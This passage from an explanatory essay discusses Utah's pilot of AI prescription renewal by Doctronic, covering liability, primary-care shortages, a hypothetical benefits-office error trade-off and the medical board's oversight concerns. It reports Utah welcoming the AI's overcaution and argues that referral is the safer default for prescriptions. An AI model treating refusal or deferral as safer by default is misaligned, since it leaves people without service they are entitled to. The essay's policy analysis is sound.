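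Utah's agreement leaves injured patients free to sue Doctronic, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state agencies that arise from the company's work. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says courts haven't yet worked out liability for AI errors, mostly because no one has brought them the question. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI.

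### When the alternative is no service

Strict matching can delay a useful system for people who have no alternative. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a report that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello thinks such barriers to care are a reason to take the pilot seriously.

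This objection can be strong, as the benefits office example shows. Suppose 6,000 people apply each day but the staff can decide only 2,000 claims, and the rest get no answer. The AI could decide all 6,000, with 120 errors, 40 more than the team can correct. Capping it at 3,000 would keep those 40 errors out of the backlog but leave 3,000 people a day without a decision. If being wrongly refused is no worse than getting no answer, the cap does more harm than good.

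The office has better options than delay, such as expanding the correction team. If each member handles eight errors a day, five more people would cover all 120, and another two or three would leave some slack. The office could also let the AI approve clear claims and leave refusals to staff. A wrong approval costs public money, but it harms the claimant only if the office later demands the money back.

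For prescriptions, the safer default is instead to refer the patient, since a wrong renewal can injure someone and an unnecessary referral mostly causes delay. Utah called the AI's overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system. A fair test also compares the AI with the service people actually get. When Utah considered whether Doctronic should need access to records from patients' in-person providers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits of access with the information ordinarily used in renewal decisions.

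The objection is weaker when an error leaves someone worse off than they would be with no service, as a false debt does. The objection also doesn't justify skipping the first step. Utah's Medical Licensing Board said it learned of the pilot only after the pilot had started, and in April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend it. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

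Caution has also delayed evidence that the pilot helps anyone, because Utah scheduled most measures of benefit for the later phases. Meanwhile, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the wider programme had grown to cover pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Under Utah's published process, each company sends a monthly report to the same small part of state government and meets with it to discuss the results. The state should therefore check how much time its reviewers have before it approves another pilot.
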